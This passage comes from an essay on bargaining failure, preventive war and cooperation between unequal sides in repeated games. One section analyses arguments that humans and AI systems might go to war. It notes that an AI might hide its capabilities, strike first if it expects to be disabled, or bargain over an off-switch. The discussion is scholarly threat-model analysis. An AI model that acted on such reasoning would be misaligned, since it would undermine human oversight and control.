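A deal can also fail when both sides have full information, if their relative strength is about to change. Suppose there are two periods with 100 units to divide in each, and one side is strong in the first period but will be weak in the second. A war in the first period decides who gets the units in both periods, but it destroys 20 percent of them, so the winner gets 160.

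At the start, the rising side can offer at most all 100 units of the first period. In the second period it will be stronger and will demand as much as it can get, leaving the declining side only what that side would then expect from war.

| Declining side's chance of winning | Falls from 0.7 to 0.3 | Falls from 0.9 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.7 × 160 = 112 | 0.9 × 160 = 144 |
| Keep the peace, at most | 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 124 | 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 108 |
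| Result | Peace is possible | The declining side attacks |

With the smaller shift, the rising side can keep the peace by giving up at least 88 of the first 100 units. It then takes 76 in the second period. With the larger shift, no concession is big enough, and the declining side starts a *preventive war*, a war to stop an opponent from becoming stronger.

The attack is rational but wasteful. War at 0.9 is worth 144 to the declining side and 16 to the rising side. Both would do better with an agreement that gave them 150 and 50, but the rising side would have to leave 50 units to its opponent in the second period, when it could take 72 by force. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem between states. Both sides would welcome a guarantee that the rising state won't exploit its future strength, but both know the guarantee would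 be worthless once that state is strong.

Who sets the terms later makes little difference here. Powell uses a more generous assumption, that the rising side might keep only what it could win by fighting and leave the rest to its opponent. Peace would then be worth up to 144 to the declining side after the smaller shift and up to 128 after the larger one. The declining side would still keep the peace in the first case and attack in the second.

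How large a shift in power must be to cause war depends on how much of the future follows it. In the two-period example, a side is better off attacking if its chance of winning is about to fall from just over 0.75 to just under 0.25. Powell studies a game without a fixed end, in which power shifts once and does not change again. If both sides care enough about the future and war destroys 20 percent of the goods, a drop of more than 25 percentage points guarantees war. The rising side can hand over only one period's worth of goods before the shift, and those goods matter less when many periods follow.

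Preventive war of this kind can happen even when neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it dislikes the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army. Austria and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans even if it never invaded, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back.

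The rising side has good reason to limit its own growth if it can do so credibly. Suppose that, in the larger shift, it could commit to stop growing while the declining side still had a 55 percent chance of winning. Peace would then be worth up to 144 units to the declining side, the same as war, and the rising side would keep 56 instead of the 16 it expects if attacked. Fearon sees something like this in the old European practice of compensation, where a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

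The historian A. J. P. Taylor believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, though he was judging a small number of cases. Jack Levy, a political scientist who has studied preventive war, argues that fear of decline alone is rarely enough to cause a war. Fearon agrees about 1914, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks their fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war.

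Powell shows that a first-strike advantage is the same problem on a shorter timescale. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarise his argument, a side that talks today instead of striking lets the advantage pass to its opponent, who can strike tomorrow.

A concession can shift power too. Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939, in part because its leaders thought he would use them to press for more. Fearon later showed that such bargaining need not end in war if each small piece of territory changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The stronger side then takes a little at a time, and the weaker side always prefers to give way. War requires a piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, that changes the odds all at once. In Powell's version, the jump must be fairly large, at least 25 percentage points when war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake.

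The models also treat each side as one decision-maker. Powell relaxes this by letting a ruling faction decide, knowing that victory would help it stay in power. Suppose that p = 0.7 and that whichever faction governs must give the other a fifth of the country's wealth. Suppose also that the rulers have a 50 percent chance of staying in power under peace and 90 percent after a victory. They would refuse any settlement that gave their country less than about 83 units. The weaker side will give up no more than 76, so the two sides go to war, although the stronger country as a whole would be better off with any settlement above 56 than with fighting.

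### How strength is chosen

The discussion so far has taken each side's strength as given. In practice, strength comes from spending on weapons and soldiers, and the peace they protect can cost more than it is worth. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that if the United States had to maintain its deterrent against the Soviet Union indefinitely, the cost might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In the 100-unit example, suppose that both sides must spend on their militaries in every period of peace and that a war would end the need to do so. If their combined spending exceeds 20 units a period, no division is left that both prefer to war.

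In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones. His explanation is that they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle.

A simple version illustrates this, using made-up numbers rather than Hirshleifer's. One side has 150 units of resources and the other has 50. Each side divides its units between fighting and production. Each unit put into production yields one unit of goods, and all the goods go into a common pool. Each side's share of the pool equals its share of total fighting effort.

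If the two sides spend A and B on fighting, the richer side gets

(200 − A − B) × A/(A + B).

If the richer side spends one more unit on fighting, its share rises but the pool shrinks by one unit. These effects balance when A(A + B) = B(200 − A − B). The same condition holds for the poorer side with A and B exchanged. Both conditions hold only if A = B, so each side spends 50. The richer side uses a third of its resources for fighting and produces 100 units of goods, while the poorer side uses everything for fighting and produces nothing. They split the 100 units equally, so both end with the same amount even though the richer side began with three times as much.

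The richer side could put more into fighting, but it already produces everything in the pool, so extra fighting would use up goods it would otherwise get a share of. The poorer side gives up little by fighting because it has little to produce with.

The two sides don't end up exactly equal when the richer side starts with more than three times as much, because the poorer side then can't match its spending. If they start with 180 and 20, the poorer side again spends everything, the richer side spends about 43, and they end up with about 94 and 43. The ratio between them falls from nine to one to about two to one, and the poorer side more than doubles its holdings.

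Hirshleifer adds that the richer side does gain on the poorer one when fighting is decisive enough, meaning that a small lead in effort brings a large lead in results. In the example with 150 and 50 units, this happens if each side's effort is raised to the fourth power before the two are compared. The richer side then spends about 69 units and ends with about 63, while the poorer side ends with 17, so the ratio between them rises above the original three to one.

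The result depends heavily on the model's omission of secure property. Neither side can keep its goods by staying out of the contest, so the richer side loses most of its wealth. The result also depends on the poorer side being able to turn all of its resources into fighting power as efficiently as its rival does, which a side with worse technology may not be able to do.

In this version the two sides can't both remain unarmed either, because if only one side arms, even slightly, it wins the whole pool. The economist Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1992 that cooperation without arms can be an equilibrium, even in a single encounter, if weapons do too little to change the odds. Suppose two unarmed sides would each have an even chance of winning a pool of 200 units. If one side moves a unit from production to arms, the pool shrinks by one unit and that side's expected share falls by half a unit.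 Raising its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points would make up that half unit, so arming is worthwhile only if it raises the chance by more.

If the odds are already 70 to 30 when nobody is armed, the weaker side has more reason to break the peace by arming. It would have received only 30 percent of the lost production, so it gains from arming if its odds improve by more than 0.15 percentage points, while the stronger side needs an improvement of more than 0.35. An unarmed peace between unequal sides therefore depends mainly on whether the weaker one can gain much from a small investment in weapons.

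### Would humans and AI systems fight?

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this theory to future AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with humanity's. Goldstein accepts that most conflicts end in a bargain because fighting harms both sides. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* notes that many social scientists would expect AI systems to compromise for the same reason. But Goldstein argues that the usual causes of failed bargaining would be especially strong between humanity and these systems.

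His first cause is poor information. He lists many reasons why nobody could predict the outcome well. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, such a war would have no precedent, biological weapons might not affect one side at all, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in new settings. These are good reasons for uncertainty, but uncertainty is different from disagreement about the odds. If humans and AI systems both thought the odds were even, the same range of deals would be acceptable however unsure they were, and risk aversion would widen it.

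Goldstein recognises this and offers three reasons why the two sides would disagree. One is that AI systems may analyse evidence very differently from people. That is possible, but he gives no evidence for it, and systems that learn from human writing and see the same test results might reach similar conclusions. Another is that each side would bluff. This is Fearon's argument, and it applies whenever one side knows more about its own strength than the other does. An AI system could have reason to hide what it can do.

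The last is human overconfidence. People who think of AI systems as tools may be certain that they would win. In the 100-unit example, no deal would then be acceptable to both sides if the AI side put its own chance of winning above 25 percent. This seems a serious danger, but it gives little support to Goldstein's claim that war could break out even if both sides acted rationally, because Fearon treats such unfounded confidence as a failure of rationality and leaves it out of his theory.

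Goldstein's case is stronger for the second cause, shifting power. He expects AI systems to improve as developers use more data and computing power, to gain some abilities suddenly, and perhaps to speed up their own improvement. Humanity would be the declining side and couldn't rely on an agreement made while it was ahead.

The scaling laws he cites describe how a model's prediction error falls as data and computing power grow. They don't measure its chance of winning a conflict, which might barely change for years and then change quickly. A test score can also jump suddenly because the test gives no credit for nearly right answers. Self-improvement could produce a large and rapid shift, but the models don't predict whether it will.

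Goldstein takes some comfort in Fearon's finding that bargaining can work when power shifts continuously. But that finding concerns shifts caused by one side's concessions. When power shifts for other reasons, as it would if AI systems kept improving, even a smooth change can lead to war if it is fast enough. The finding is more relevant to what the two sides might negotiate over. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over an AI system's right to improve itself, since even a limited right would shift some power, but in Fearon's model the two sides can agree on small steps of this kind. An off-switch is harder to divide into steps, because giving it up could change the odds all at once.

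Unlike Germany in 1914, which couldn't control how fast Russia grew, humanity may be able to slow or halt AI progress without a war, because people build the AI systems. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capability. But humanity isn't a single decision-maker, and a developer that profits from faster progress may resist a cap that would be good for people as a whole.

The declining side usually starts preventive wars, since the rising side gains by waiting. But an AI system that expected humans to attack or disable it might act first. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that writers on AI risk had neglected this possibility. They had mostly worried that a system would do harm in pursuing its assigned goal, not that it would see people as a threat to its existence.

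Goldstein's third cause is a shortage of *focal points*, Schelling's term for conspicuous limits that each side expects the other to respect. Armies have often stopped at a coastline or refrained from using poison gas without any formal agreement. Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game, in which each side holds back only if it is at least 50 percent sure that the other will too.

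This argument is more about how a war would escalate than about how it would start. The lack of limits may even make war less likely to start, contrary to what Goldstein fears, because it would make war more destructive and so give both sides more reason to avoid it, provided that they foresee this. If both expect a war to destroy 60 units instead of 20, the bargaining range widens from 20 units to 60. Fearon also doubts that two parties who could talk would remain stuck in an assurance game if coordination were their only problem.

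It may also be unclear who could make a deal on behalf of the AI systems. Goldstein argues that AI systems wouldn't need a government to fight, since loosely organised groups can wage a guerrilla war. A peace agreement requires more organisation. If thousands of separate systems can act on their own, a promise from some of them doesn't restrain the rest, and humans would have less reason to make concessions in return.

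He also limits his argument to AI systems that are not vastly stronger than people. Vastly stronger systems would lose almost nothing in a conflict, and he compares humanity's position in that case to that of ants under someone's foot. A bargaining range would still exist in theory. With p = 0.99 and a war that destroyed a single unit, humanity would expect 0.99 units from fighting and could get at most 1.99 from a deal.

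## Repeated dealings between unequal sides

In the 100-unit example, the first-strike advantage means that no way of dividing the units is safe from attack if the two sides meet only once. If they will meet again, a side that attacks today can lose the later benefits of peace, and that loss may be larger than what it gains from the attack.

To see how much larger, we can treat the example as a series of limited raids. Each round brings 100 new units, such as a harvest. A raid or a war affects only that round's units, and both sides enter the next round as strong as before.

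### How much patience peace requires

Suppose each side keeps the peace until the other attacks, and then attacks in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash described it in the 1950s. A side that breaks the peace gains T − R once. From the next round on it loses R − P every round, because it now gets P from war instead of R from peace. At a discount factor of δ, those later losses are worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Attacking doesn't pay if

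T − R ≤ δ(R − P)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

When the sides are equal (p = 0.5), a side that raids gains 13 units but loses 10 in each later round, so cooperation lasts only if each side's δ is at least 13/23, or about 0.565.

At p = 0.6 the two sides need very different amounts of patience. The stronger side gains 22 units from a raid and loses only 2 in each later round, so it needs a δ of at least 22/24, or 0.917. If it discounts the future only because the dealings might end, it must expect at least 11 more rounds on average. The weaker side gains 4 and loses 18, so it needs a δ of only 4/22, or 0.182. Maor (2010) notes in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* that grim trigger is an equilibrium only if each player's discount factor is above that player's threshold. Peace therefore depends on the stronger side's patience, and extra patience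 on the weaker side can't make up for it if the stronger side is too impatient.

At p = 0.7 the stronger side prefers war to an equal peace. It would therefore be better off under endless retaliation than under that peace, so it won't keep the peace however patient it is.

Repetition also fails to keep the peace if both sides know which round will be the last. Each will attack in that round because the other cannot retaliate later. Since keeping the peace in the second-to-last round cannot prevent those attacks, both sides will attack then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extension of this argument by the philosophers Becker and Cudd, in which nobody knows the last round but both sides know that the chance of another round will eventually fall and stay low. In the example at p = 0.6, the stronger side would attack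 once that chance fell below 92 percent, while the weaker side's own incentives would have kept it peaceful until the chance fell below 18 percent.

People defect less than this reasoning predicts. In experiments with a fixed number of rounds, they behave much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. One explanation is that a player who sees even a small chance that the opponent will always return cooperation has reason to cooperate until near the end.

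### Buying peace with an unequal share

The stronger side refuses an equal peace at p = 0.7, but the weaker side can offer it more than half. If they divide each harvest 60 to 40, the stronger side gains 21 units from a raid and loses 4 in each later round, so its threshold is 21/25, or 0.84. The weaker side gains 5 from a raid and loses 16 in each later round, so its threshold is 5/21, or 0.238. The weaker side gets 10 units a round less than it would from an equal split, but 16 more than it would from war.

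A larger payment makes the stronger side easier to satisfy and the weaker side harder:

| Stronger side's share at p = 0.7 | Lowest δ for the stronger side | Lowest δ for the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None is enough | 0 |
| 60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 65 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 70 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 75 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

In this example, unequal strength makes peace harder to keep only when the division doesn't reflect it. If both sides have the same δ, the division that needs the least patience gives the stronger side about 67 units and requires a δ of 0.565, the same as for equal sides with an equal split. To keep the peace, each side must receive at least (1 − δ)T + δP. The two values of T add up to 126 and the two values of P to 80 for any p up to 0.8, where a surprise attack by the stronger side becomes certain to succeed. The two shares must therefore add up to at least 126 − 46δ. Only 100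 units are available, so δ must be at least 0.565.

This assumes that the payments don't make the stronger side stronger still, as territorial concessions can.

Maor studies a further problem, which is that the weaker side may not know how patient the stronger side is. Suppose they have agreed on a 60 to 40 split, and an impatient opponent would attack at once. If the weaker side keeps the peace with such an opponent, it is left with 9 units in the first round, instead of 24 if it had also attacked. If its own δ is 0.9, the weaker side values a lasting peace enough to take this risk as long as the chance of a patient opponent is above about 10 percent. At a δ of 0.5, the chance must be above 58 percent.

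Power can also mean something other than strength in a fight. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, define it as the ability to benefit a partner. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can pay a cost c to help the other. Help from the powerful player is worth (1 + g)b and help from the weak player is worth (1 − g)b, where g measures the inequality between them. The powerful player therefore gives more than it receives. If the same player is always the powerful one, reciprocal cooperation is stable only when

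δ > c/((1 − g)b).

This is the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) for the powerful player, which has less to lose if cooperation ends. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, equal players need a δ above 0.4. At g = 0.5, the powerful player needs a δ above 0.8 and the weak one needs only 0.27. At g = 0.6 or more, no δ is high enough for the powerful player. The paper's simulations also show cooperation declining as inequality grows.

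Side payments, which the model leaves out, would help here too. If the weak player at g = 0.5 adds a payment of 0.3 to its help in every round, the powerful player's threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while the weak player's rises to 0.47.

### The folk theorem

Each player in a repeated game has a minimum payoff that it can secure by making its best reply, even when the other player tries to keep that payoff as low as possible. According to the *folk theorem*, if both players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each more than its minimum can be sustained in an equilibrium of the repeated game.

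At p = 0.7, the weaker side can hurt the stronger side most by attacking. The stronger side's best reply is to attack too, so its minimum is 56 units. By the same reasoning, the weaker side's minimum is 24. Very patient sides can therefore maintain any peaceful division that gives the stronger side between 56 and 76 units. This is the same bargaining range as before, but without the first-strike problem.

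A division of 75 to 25 satisfies the theorem as well as one of 60 to 40 does, because the theorem sets only a minimum payoff for each player, not a standard of fairness. A side that can secure little by fighting may therefore have to accept a small share in peace. The theorem also allows much worse arrangements. For example, the stronger side might raid every tenth round without any response, because the weaker side would still average about 37 units. Permanent war is an equilibrium too. With so many possible outcomes, the theorem can't predict which one two sides will reach.

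Repetition can still help even a very weak side. At p = 0.9, the weaker side yields in a single encounter because yielding leaves it 15 of the 100 units, while it would expect only 8 from fighting. A threat to fight forever would not be credible, because carrying it out would leave the weaker side 7 units worse off in every round than yielding.

A shorter punishment works better. Suppose the two sides divide each harvest 80 to 20, fight for one round after any breach, then return to the same division. A raid gains the stronger side 5 units, but it loses 8 in the next round, so it keeps the peace if its δ is at least 0.625. The weaker side must also be willing to fight that round. Yielding would save it 7 units, but the two sides would still have to fight a round before peace could resume, so it would lose 12 units in the following round. It therefore fights if its δ is at least 0.583. The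 weaker side ends up with 20 units a round instead of 15 because the prospect of peace makes it willing to fight a war it expects to lose.

### Tit-for-tat and forgiveness

Under grim trigger, peace ends permanently if one side attacks by accident or wrongly believes that the other has attacked. In the 60 to 40 division at p = 0.7, the weaker side would then lose 16 units a round and the stronger side 4.

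*Tit-for-tat* is more forgiving. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so one defection brings one defection in return. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Tit-for-tat won. It also won a second tournament of 63 programs, whose entrants all knew the results of the first. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated at once, forgave quickly and was easy to understand. Later work has made scholars more cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that tit-for-tat finished fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication of Axelrod's tournament two decades later.

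All these tournaments gave both players the same payoffs. Tit-for-tat protects a weaker side much less. At p = 0.6 and an equal division, the stronger side can raid in one round, accept the counter-raid peacefully in the next, and then raid again. It gets 72 and 36 in turn, an average of 54, which is more than the 50 it gets from peace. A very patient stronger side will keep raiding an opponent that uses tit-for-tat, although grim trigger would have stopped it. The weaker side would lose by alternating raids in the same way, because it would get 54 and 18, an average of 36, compared with 50 from peace.

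The weaker side must therefore offer more to keep the peace if its strategy is forgiving. To satisfy a perfectly patient stronger side, it must offer more than 80p units if it threatens permanent war, and more than 90p if it uses tit-for-tat. At p = 0.7, these thresholds are 56 and 63 units. Tit-for-tat requires a larger offer because taking turns at raiding destroys only 10 units a round, while open war destroys 20. A division of 65 to 35 is enough for tit-for-tat to keep the peace, as long as the stronger side's δ is at least 0.8.

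Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly, since one accidental raid sets off a long series of counter-raids. If both sides use it and occasionally make mistakes, all four outcomes become equally common over a long game, however rare the mistakes are. In the 65 to 35 case, the stronger side's average would fall from 65 to about 62 and the weaker side's from 35 to about 28.

The usual remedy is *generous tit-for-tat*, in which a player overlooks some defections at random. Per Molander calculated in 1985 how generous a very patient player can be before the opponent gains by defecting. The limit is the smaller of

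1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

This formula uses the opponent's payoffs, which makes no difference in Molander's symmetric game but matters a good deal here. In the 65 to 35 division at p = 0.7, the weaker side can overlook at most a fifth of the stronger side's raids, while the stronger side can overlook about half of the weaker side's. The weaker side can therefore forgive less, even though it would suffer more from a series of mistaken counter-raids.

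### Extortion

A player can also use repetition to take an unequal share from an opponent of equal strength. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduces *zero-determinant strategies*, which let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. Some of these strategies are extortionate, meaning that they keep the player's gain over mutual defection at a chosen multiple of the opponent's.

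Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, and a multiple of three. The extortioner decides each move by chance, depending on what happened in the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The opponent's best reply is to cooperate in every round. Both players then cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, and the extortioner defects alone in the other 4. The extortioner averages about 3.73 per round and the opponent about 1.91, which are 2.73 and 0.91 more than they would get from mutual defection. If the opponent defects more often to punish the extortioner, it lowers its own payoff as well. A longer memory doesn't help the opponent either. Press and Dyson prove that against an extortioner who remembers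 only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory does exactly as well as some strategy that also remembers only the last round.

The extortioner can raise the multiple only so far, because the opponent needs some reason to cooperate. As the multiple grows, the extortioner's best payoff approaches 4.33, while the opponent's falls towards 1, the payoff the opponent could get by always defecting.

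An opponent who understands the strategy may still refuse to go along, hoping the extortioner will lower its demand. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with less. Refusal can work only if the extortioner is watching and willing to change, so a person who knows that the opponent is a fixed program has little to gain by holding out. Experiments with human players fit this account. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs, and the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the games were long and the players knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

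Critics replied that extortion does badly in a population where successful strategies spread. When two extortioners meet, each insists on gaining three times as much as the other. Both demands can hold only if neither gains anything, so each gets 1. This happens more often as extortioners become more common. In simulations by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, extortion was fairly common in very small populations but almost vanished in populations of more than ten. In Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin's tournament of nineteen strategies, an extortionate strategy won the second-highest number of matches but had the second-lowest total score. A generous zero-determinant strategy had the highest total score, although it won very few matches. Extortioners could avoid the problem by recognising one another, but *Evolutionary instability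 of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would be short-lived, because opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition.

This reply has much less force when the same side is always stronger. A state that extorts from a weaker neighbour doesn't have to play against copies of itself, and its success doesn't create many rivals that make the same demands. The weaker side can refuse, but it can't count on evolution to remove the extortioner.

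Fixed differences in strength also change the starting point for extortion. At p = 0.7, mutual defection gives the stronger side 56 units and the weaker side 24, so even if the stronger side claims only an equal gain over war, it ends up far ahead. Under a 60 to 40 agreement, the stronger side could use Press and Dyson's method to raid in about 23 percent of rounds, which would give it an average of about 65 units and the weaker side about 33. If it instead demanded a share of 65 units and never raided, the weaker side would keep 35. Both sides therefore have reason to replace raids with regular payments.

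*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) shows that a weaker side has only a limited ability to enforce a fair division with the same mathematics. In a game where helping costs the two players different amounts, one player can sometimes force equal payoffs, but can't force a division in proportion to each player's costs. Enforcement also takes time, because a player must correct each departure from the target in later rounds. If δ is too low, the game is likely to end before the corrections are complete. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, even tit-for-tat can guarantee equal payoffs only if the game never ends and players don't discount the future.

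### A victim that can still retaliate

The weaker side's protection in all these games comes from what it can do in later rounds, so it must survive each attack with enough strength to fight again. Even a small loss of strength can remove that protection. In the 60 to 40 division at p = 0.7, the stronger side gets only 4 units a round less from war than from peace. If its first raid also destroys enough weapons to raise its chance of winning later wars from 0.7 to 0.75, it expects 60 units a round from war, the same as from peace. Retaliation then leaves it no worse off than peace would, so it will raid however patient it is. If the first attack destroys the weaker side, there are no later rounds in which to punish the attacker.

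## Experiments and simulations with unequal power

In the previous examples, each side always works out what it stands to gain and acts on it. People often don't, so researchers have also tested unequal games with volunteers, who usually play for small sums, and with simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. The effect on cooperation depends on whether the stronger player earns more from the same outcome, has more to contribute, or can punish more severely.

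### Simulated populations

In the model by Colnaghi and colleagues, the powerful player gives more help than it receives, so it needs more patience to keep cooperating. Their simulations set tit-for-tat against a strategy that always defects. If the same players are always powerful, a population of cooperators is stable as long as partners are likely enough to meet again. A population of defectors is stable at any power gap because a lone cooperator finds nobody to cooperate with, so cooperation may never start even under conditions where it could last.

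They also let power change hands, so that each player is powerful half the time. A player can then treat partners differently, for instance by cooperating with equals and defecting against weaker partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this almost never does better than treating all partners alike. In a simulated population of 500, the winners usually either used tit-for-tat with everyone or defected against everyone, depending on how likely partners were to meet again. A strategy that cooperated with equals and defected against everyone else did better only when that likelihood fell within a narrow range.

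The result is different in the Snowdrift game, which is Chicken under another name. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each can shovel or wait. Both benefit if the road is cleared, and the total work is the same whether they share it or one of them does it all. With a benefit of 1 each and total work of 0.8, equal players get 0.6 each by shovelling together. A driver who shovels alone gets 0.2, one who waits while the other shovels gets 1, and both get nothing if neither shovels. A power gap of 0.5 changes the benefits to 0.5 for the powerful player and 1.5 for the weak one:

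| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Powerful player** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| **Weak player** | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The powerful player now has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences and the weak one still has Chicken preferences, so they are playing Called Bluff. In a single encounter, the powerful player waits and the weak one shovels. When partners in the simulations are unlikely to meet again, the most successful strategy behaves in much the same way. It cooperates with equal and stronger partners and defects against weaker ones. When partners are likely to meet again, cooperating with everyone does better.

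Colnaghi and colleagues explain that weak players can accept doing the work because others will do it for them when they are powerful. A permanently weak player never gets that benefit, but it would still rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

### Unequal payoffs

Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had people play 40 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. In some pairs both players had high payoffs, and in others both had low ones. In the unequal pairs, one player had the high payoffs and the other had the low ones, and both knew this.

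| Pair | T | R | P | S | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 59% |
| Both low | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 70% |
| One of each | 18 and 12 | 12 and 8 | 6 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 39% |

Each player in an unequal pair had the same payoffs as someone in an equal pair. Grim trigger also requires the same patience from every player, since (T − R)/(T − P) is one half in both the high and the low game. Players who cared only about their own points would have no reason to behave differently in unequal pairs, yet cooperation was at least 20 percentage points lower there.

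The low-payoff player was more likely to defect after both had cooperated. The high-payoff player started cooperation more often and put up with more defection. Beckenkamp and colleagues suggest that the low-payoff player may have wanted to even out the earnings. If that player defected alone in a quarter of the rounds and both cooperated in the rest, each would average 9 points a round. With constant cooperation, the high-payoff player would get 12 points a round and the low-payoff player 8.

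Most of the older experiments that Beckenkamp and colleagues review found less cooperation in unequal games than in equal ones. In 1973 Sheposh and Gallo had 80 people play 50 rounds for real money. When one player's payoffs were three times the other's, cooperation was 31 percent, compared with 39 percent in equal games. The disadvantaged players cooperated in 25 percent of rounds and the advantaged ones in 37 percent. Croson (1999) added 10 points to one player's payoffs in every cell and subtracted 10 from the other's, which leaves the gains and losses from defecting unchanged. Cooperation was 62.5 percent, compared with 77.5 percent between equals, but the advantaged and disadvantaged players behaved alike. Schellenberg (1964) paid students in course credit and found no significant difference between equal and unequal games.

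The best evidence that people were reacting to how their payoffs compared comes from Talley (1974). Telling players each other's payoffs increased cooperation in equal games and reduced it in unequal ones.

Colnaghi and colleagues cite several of these experiments in support of their model, but the experiments support it less than they appear to. In the model, the powerful player's benefit from cooperation shrinks while its cost stays the same. In the game that Beckenkamp and colleagues used, the disadvantaged player gains less from both cooperating and defecting, by the same proportion. Cooperation in that game seems to be low because players dislike being behind, a motive that Colnaghi and colleagues' model leaves out.

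That dislike could also threaten the unequal divisions that secure peace in the 100-unit example. A split of 65 to 35 may serve both sides' interests and still seem intolerable to the side with 35. But the disadvantaged players in these experiments could express their resentment at little risk, since defecting took only a few points from them and proportionally as much from their partners. A weaker side that expects to lose badly in a war has a stronger reason to accept an unfair peace.

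The order of moves also affects cooperation. *Asymmetric payoffs in simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma games* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2007) also found less cooperation between unequal players than between equal ones when both moved at the same time. When the players took turns, cooperation was highest if the disadvantaged player moved first, possibly because the advantaged player then moves last and has no disadvantage to correct.

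### Unequal resources and productivity

Inequality can also help cooperation. Colnaghi and colleagues describe *Social dilemmas among unequals*, a 2019 study in which Hauser and others examined games where players contribute to a common project. Reciprocal cooperation breaks down when players start with very unequal resources, but unequal resources can promote it if the rewards of cooperation are unequal as well.

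A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two players share 60 units, and each must decide whether to put all its units into a common pool or keep them. The pool multiplies each player's contribution by that player's productivity, and the two split the total equally. With productivity below 2, a contributor gets back less than it put in, so keeping the units is dominant in a single round. If the game is repeated and both use grim trigger, the lowest discount factors that sustain cooperation are:

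| Productivity of A and B | Units held by A and B | Lowest δ for A | Lowest δ for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.6 | 30 and 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 and 1.6 | 40 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1.6 and 1.6 | 48 and 12 | None is enough | 0.06 |
| 1.9 and 1.3 | 30 and 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 1.9 and 1.3 | 40 and 20 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 1.9 and 1.3 | 20 and 40 | 0.04 | 0.74 |

When the players are equally productive, the richer one is harder to keep in the project. If they contribute 48 and 12 units, the richer player gets back 48 and so gains nothing from cooperating. When one player, A, is more productive, the other, B, is harder to keep, because B's contribution earns little. Moving 10 units from B to A then gives B less to withhold and more to lose if A stops contributing, so the patience required for cooperation falls from 0.37 to 0.18. Moving 10 units from A to B instead raises it to 0.74.

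It is easier to keep the richer side cooperating if its resources are also the more productive ones in the joint project, but a gap in resources makes cooperation harder if the weaker side is more productive.

### Unequal power to punish

Evidence is mixed on whether giving players unequal power to punish promotes cooperation. According to Colnaghi and colleagues, Bone and others (2016) found that it did in a Prisoner's Dilemma where players could choose how much to invest. Nikiforakis and others (2010) found no such benefit when players could only cooperate or defect. Adjustable investment may matter because it lets a player under threat give a little more without risking everything, but this is a guess.

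How the stronger player uses its power also matters. Kopelman (2009) found that unequal power to punish was more effective when the stronger player used it to encourage joint cooperation rather than to exploit the partner. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found that power over the choice of partner increased extortion. A player whose partner can easily replace it has little bargaining power, even if nobody attacks it.

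### How people treat cooperative machines

Experiments with AI partners show how people treat a partner that can do little to them. The human is rarely the weaker side in these experiments. In nearly all of them, the human and the machine face the same payoffs, only small sums are at stake, and neither can remove the other from the game.

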